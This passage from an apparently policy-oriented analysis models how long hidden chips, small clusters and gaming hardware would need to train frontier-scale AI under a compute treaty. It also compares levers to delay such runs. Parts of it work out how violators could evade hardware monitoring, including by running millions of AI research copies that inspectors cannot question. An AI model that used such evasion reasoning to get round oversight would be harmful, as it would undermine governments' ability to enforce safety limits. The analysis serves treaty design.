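| Enrollment share | 9-fold (30%) | 200-fold (61%) | 500-fold (77%) |

For hardware with many owners, the main uncertainty is how many of them would join, so better data on graphics card sales would barely improve the estimate for gaming machines. For missing chips, the number of chips matters most, followed by how many of them one organizer controls. Utilization hardly matters for any of the three, although engineers can measure it better than the other inputs.

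Setting every input to its most favorable value, and then to its least favorable, gives the widest range of training times the inputs allow. For missing chips and a target of 10^26 FLOP, that range is 8 hours to 1.6 years. For small clusters and older accelerators, it is 8 days to 3,400 years.

These ranges are much too wide because the four inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of being worse than its least favorable value. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are worse is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. A treaty designed around that case would guard against something far less likely than the 5 percent chance for any single input.

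A better method is the square-root rule for independent errors, already used with the formula's round numbers. For the slow end of the range, the number of missing chips could be lower than its middle value by a factor of 3, utilization by 1.5, pooling efficiency by 3 and enrollment share by 5. The logarithms of these factors are 1.10, 0.41, 1.10 and 1.61. The square root of the sum of their squares is 2.27, and e^2.27 is about 9.7. The slow end is therefore about 9.7 times the middle estimate of the training time, not the 67 times that multiplying the four factors would give. The same calculation for the fast end gives a factor of 6.8.

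For a target of 10^26 FLOP, this method gives:

| Hardware | Middle estimate | Combined range | Every input at its extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | 9 days | 1.3 to 84 days | 8 hours to 1.6 years |
| Small clusters and older accelerators | 7.9 years | 3 months to 230 years | 8 days to 3,400 years |
| Gaming cards and laptops | 19 years | 3 months to 360 years | 13 days to 3,000 years |

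Suppose each input's range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. The combined range then has roughly the same chance, and small clusters and older accelerators have about a one in four chance of reaching 10^26 FLOP within 2.2 years, even though the middle estimate is nearly eight years. This one in four chance assumes that someone attempts the run and that inspectors don't stop it. It is also only as reliable as the input ranges, most of which are judgments.

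Some of the inputs are also correlated. A government that hid chips on purpose would probably have many of them, control nearly all of them and keep them in a few places. The amount, enrollment share and pooling efficiency of missing chips would then all be high. If those three were perfectly correlated, the fast end of the range would fall from 1.3 days to about 12 hours. For small clusters and gaming machines, enrolling a larger share of owners means more sites and a greater pooling loss, so the fast ends of their ranges are probably too fast.

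Random sampling can handle such connections better than a formula. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes such estimates of how many chips each major developer uses, with a median and a 90 percent range for every step. Sampling also makes it easy to keep efficiencies from exceeding 100 percent. But it would not make the answer more certain here, because the enrollment share would still be a guess.

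The ranges above assume a target of 10^26 FLOP. If the target could be anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, it would vary by a factor of 1,000, more than any other input. It would then account for three-quarters of the total uncertainty for missing chips and about half for the other hardware. The 1.5-fold error in Epoch AI's count of the world's chips matters much less, since including it would raise the slow-direction factor for missing chips only from 9.7 to 10.1.

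## How the answer changes as chips wear out and methods improve

The training times calculated so far are based on the hardware and methods of late 2026, but MIRI wants its treaty to last for decades. Over that time the chips outside the monitored facilities will wear out, and better methods will get more training out of the ones that still work.

The effective remainder accounts for both. It is the computing power outside the facilities, multiplied by how much training methods have improved since the starting date. Each year it changes as follows:

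next year's effective remainder = this year's × survival factor × algorithmic progress + new sales

New sales count at the new year's methods. If half of all chips fail within five years, the yearly survival factor is 0.5^(1/5), or 0.87. With no new sales, three rates of progress give very different paths:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Yearly change in the effective remainder | Time to grow tenfold | Size after ten years |
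|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls 13 percent | Never | 0.25 times |
| 1.5-fold | Grows 1.3-fold | 8.6 years | 14 times |
| Threefold | Grows 2.6-fold | 2.4 years | 15,000 times |

The effective computing power left outside the agreement shrinks only if methods improve by less than about 1.15-fold a year, and the slowest measured rate is 1.57-fold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reports rates of 16- to 60-fold a year for copying existing models. At those rates, the effective computing power outside the agreement would grow tenfold in 7 to 11 months.

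### When each target comes within reach

Each target is a fixed level of capability, the level a model could reach if trained with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP using the methods of late 2026. The table gives the date when a two-year training run could first reach each target. The lawful hardware is the middle case for gaming machines, small clusters and older accelerators combined. Together they would now need 5.6 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

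| Hardware and target | No progress | 1.5-fold progress | Threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful hardware, 10^26 FLOP | Never | Late 2030 | Early 2028 |
| Lawful hardware, 10^27 FLOP | Never | Mid-2039 | Mid-2030 |
| One cluster of 16 H100s, 10^26 FLOP | Never | Mid-2038 | Early 2031 |
| One cluster of 16 H100s, 10^27 FLOP | Never | Early 2044 | Spring 2033 |
| Missing chips, 10^26 FLOP | Now, until 2058 | Now | Now |
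| Missing chips, 10^27 FLOP | Now, until 2042 | Now | Now |

The rows for a single cluster leave out wear because the owner could replace failed chips with second-hand ones and stay at the limit. These rows matter most for a treaty's long-term future, since the owner wouldn't need anyone else's help. Astral Codex Ten describes this danger in explaining Plan A: once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines, and countries that distrust each other can no longer make a deal. The planners want to finish before that happens, and they think it is a few decades away. That is about right if methods improve 1.5-fold a year and the danger starts at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, since one cluster could then train a dangerous model in two years starting in about 2051. If methods improve threefold a year, clusters would reach that point in only nine years.

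Wear does very little to solve the problem of missing chips. In the middle case, so many chips are missing that even after 30 years of failures, the ones still working could perform 10^26 FLOP in two years.

Plan A treats hidden chips as less of a threat. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This is compatible with a nine-day training run because an intelligence explosion is a much more distant goal, and a secret project would have to do a lot of research to reach it.

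### How much the assumptions matter

The assumed five-year half-life for chips is probably too short, judging by how long older data-center chips have lasted. With a nine-year half-life, effective computing power outside the agreement would grow tenfold in 7.0 years instead of 8.6 if methods improved 1.5-fold a year, and in about 2.3 years instead of 2.4 if they improved threefold a year. Better data on chip failures would therefore hardly change the answer unless methods had almost stopped improving.

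The two-year standard also makes fairly little difference to the answer. If methods improve threefold a year, two years is longer than the longest useful training run, so a violator would do better to start later and train for about a year. For 10^26 FLOP on lawful hardware, that would bring the finish forward by only three months.

A more serious problem is that the model holds pooling efficiency and enrollment constant. Researchers are still improving distributed training. Doubling the pooling efficiency of all the lawful hardware would bring the projected dates forward by 2.6 years at 1.5-fold annual progress, or by about nine months at threefold.

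The model also assumes that new methods help every machine equally. Some methods will need more memory than a gaming card has, or number formats that old chips lack. That would slow the growth of the effective remainder, but nobody has measured by how much.

The rate of progress matters far more than any of these, and it is the input a treaty would try hardest to change.

### Would progress slow under a treaty?

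MIRI's draft would restrict research on more capable AI, and its hardware rules would stop large experiments outside the monitored facilities. How much the hardware rules would slow progress depends on how much computing power that progress needs.

The best evidence that efficiency gains depend on large amounts of computing power comes from Gundlach and colleagues. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimate that 88 percent of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) come from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a correction to how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that seemed to come from new inventions may have come from applying these two changes at larger scale.

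A measured rate of progress can be misleading because it depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models that all use one modern design, a transformer with a mixture of experts (which activates only part of the network for each token). These models become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which implies no progress. If a treaty froze the size of training runs, the gains measured against the LSTM would stop.

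Limits on scale could also make discoveries harder. A method that helps only in large runs may show little benefit in a small test, so researchers might drop it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on computing power may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is less encouraging for treaty drafters. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the papers that introduced them. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

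Eight H100s is half of what MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without monitoring. The list covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and later tests of whether a method still helps at scale.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributed. If two changes produced most of the gains, losing half of the 36 innovations could remove almost none of those gains or almost all of them, depending on which half. The transformer is a difficult case for anyone relying on hardware limits, because developers needed huge clusters to get its full benefit but not to invent it. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight P100s. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in under an hour.

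Hardware limits might hold back innovation more in future. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and those with significant training experiments would typically need 10^24 FLOP, which is where MIRI's ban begins. But researchers with less hardware would try to use it more efficiently, and they might concentrate on methods suited to small machines, which a violator could also use.

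Better data is another reason to doubt that hardware limits are enough. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that models kept improving over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks data explains this better than scale does. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress, and cites DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained under hardware constraints.

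A sudden breakthrough on modest hardware would be worse for a treaty than steady improvement. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the reply that such breakthroughs have been rare and that there is little reason to expect more of them under Plan A. That is reasonable as a base rate, but if a treaty lasts for decades, even a rare breakthrough could happen in that time.

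So governments would probably have to restrict algorithmic research too. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks some restrictions are likely to be necessary for any halt longer than a few months. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and untracked hardware as only difficult to deal with. Few people can do frontier research, so it is easier to notice if a government recruits them for a secret program, and inspectors could interview them regularly. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state might not let inspectors into its classified laboratories even if it had nothing to hide.

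These restrictions would also fail if AI systems could do the research. In the middle case, one organizer has enough missing chips to run more than 7 million copies of a model, which inspectors could not interview. Whether the copies would make fast progress depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this in two ways, with opposite results. In its basic model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so extra research effort can make up for the shortage. After accounting for the growing size of frontier experiments, it found that the two are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without more computing power.

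A well-enforced treaty could plausibly slow progress in training methods from threefold a year to about 1.5-fold, because it would end large experiments and make publishing risky. Slowing it to below 1.15-fold, where the effective computing power outside the treaty would start to shrink, looks much harder, because small experiments and better data would have to stop yielding gains almost completely.

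### New consumer hardware

Under most proposals, stores would keep selling graphics cards, computers and phones. Plan A's forecasters expect consumer computing power to double by the mid-2030s if it keeps growing at its present rate, according to Astral Codex Ten. That works out to about 8 percent a year.

The cost of a given amount of chip speed falls about 30 percent a year by the same account, but gaming cards have improved more slowly. Training speed rose roughly 13 percent a year from the RTX 4060 to the RTX 5060, which came out two years later. At that rate, if people kept about as many cards as now, their total speed would double in six years instead of nine. Plan A's estimate may be a little low, but it is the right order of magnitude. An AI-driven economic boom could make it far too low.

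Leaving aside algorithmic progress, the world's gaming machines would have twice their present computing power after nine years of 8 percent annual growth, but only 29 percent of it after nine years without new sales. This sevenfold difference is small compared with algorithmic progress, which at threefold a year would amount to a factor of nearly 20,000 over the same period.

Plan A proposes two responses if consumer chip production seems on track to roughly double from its current level. One is cap-and-trade, in which governments would fix the total computing power that manufacturers could sell each year and manufacturers could trade permits within that total. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Plan A could also combine the two, capping sales of ordinary chips but not of redesigned ones. Astral Codex Ten expects a brief tax that would hold demand at about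 its 2034 level until the new designs were ready.

A cap on sales would limit growth in the stock of devices but not reverse it. If the cap held yearly sales at twice today's level, the stock would keep growing for some years, until computing power wore out as fast as manufacturers added it. A stock twice the present size would raise the gaming hardware usable in one run from 550 H100e to 1,100 in the middle case. Once the stock stopped growing, only better methods would increase its effective size. A cap looks feasible because governments know how to run one of this kind and a few companies make nearly all the chips, but ordinary buyers would pay higher prices.

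Redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI models would do more, because new devices would add nothing to the computing power outside the agreement and old ones would gradually fail. It is much less clear whether anyone can make such a chip. It would have to block training while still running games and finished AI models, which use much of the same arithmetic, and resist owners' attempts to remove the restriction. IAPS found it highly difficult to write a technical definition that separates consumer chips from AI chips and that chip designers couldn't get around, and it knew of no adequate proposal. A treaty would need such a definition to decide which designs were exempt from the cap.

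### Comparing the levers

A treaty's drafters could lower the cluster threshold, limit memory, stop sales of new consumer chips or slow research. The natural way to compare these measures is by how long each would delay the date when two years of training on lawful hardware could reach a given target.

A one-time cut in hardware causes a fixed delay, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which hardware is cut divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective computing power. With no new sales, halving all the lawful hardware would add a delay of 2.6 years if methods improve 1.5-fold a year, but only nine months if they improve threefold. The benefit of slowing progress, by contrast, accumulates every year.

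In the table's baseline, consumer hardware grows 8 percent a year while small clusters and older accelerators wear out. Each lever takes effect at the end of 2026. "Half pace" means methods take twice as long to improve by the same amount, so threefold progress becomes 1.7-fold and 1.5-fold becomes 1.2-fold.

| | 10^26 FLOP, threefold progress | 10^26 FLOP, 1.5-fold progress | 10^27 FLOP, 1.5-fold progress |
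|---|---|---|---|
| Date with no lever | Start of 2028 | End of 2029 | Late 2035 |
| Threshold lowered from 16 H100e to 8 | 2 months later | 6 months later | 2 months later |
| Memory limit | 5 months later | 10 months later | 4 months later |
| No new consumer chips | 1 month later | 11 months later | 3.7 years later |
| Algorithmic progress at half pace | 14 months later | 3.4 years later | 7.3 years later |

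The row for the lower threshold uses the square-root rule, under which lowering the threshold removes 29 percent of the hardware in small sets. For an owner working alone, the lower threshold would halve the cluster. Progress would offset that in 1.7 years at 1.5-fold a year, or in about eight months at threefold a year.

The memory row probably overstates the effect of MIRI's memory limit. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles a violator's costs, so the table halves what small clusters and older accelerators contribute. That is fair for someone who buys hardware in order to cheat, but less so for someone who already owns it.

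Slowing research adds the most time in every column. It also seems to directly restrict the fewest people, since Barnett thinks only a small group can advance the frontier, whereas stopping consumer sales would affect the buyers of more than 40 million desktop graphics cards a year. But a government can't simply order progress to run at half pace. While drafters know what a threshold of 8 H100e requires of an owner, nobody knows how many interviews and bans it would take to halve the pace of progress, or whether inspectors could tell that it had halved.

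Among the hardware measures, the memory limit offers the best trade-off for the 10^26 target. It affects only owners of AI chips and, even if the table exaggerates its effect, probably delays reaching that target about as much as a lower threshold would. A lower threshold would also require inspectors to look for smaller and more numerous clusters. Barnett suggests that governments could reduce the need for either measure by acting earlier to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large data centers instead.

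Stopping consumer sales is worth considering only if progress is already slow and the danger starts at a high target. In the first column, it would inconvenience tens of millions of people to gain a month. Plan A's cap would gain nothing in any of the three columns, because it would take effect at about the last baseline date or later. The cap would matter more if methods had almost stopped improving, because the remainder would then grow mainly through rising sales.

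The ranking also depends on how many households would join an illegal run. If 5 percent of gaming machines were enrolled instead of 0.1 percent, they could already reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months, and limits on new sales would come too late to prevent a run of that size.

None of the three hardware levers would affect missing chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP within days. If danger starts at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, however, it could still be delayed. In the middle case, that target would come within reach of a two-year run on the missing chips in late 2027 if methods improve threefold a year, or in early 2030 if they improve 1.5-fold. Halving the number of missing chips, by tracing 99.25 percent of the world's stock instead of 98.5 percent, would delay this by nine months at the faster pace or 2.6 years at the slower one. Halving the pace of research would delay it by 14 months or about ten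 years, respectively. If research restrictions were only partly effective, a better search for chips could easily gain more time than they would, particularly while methods were still improving quickly.
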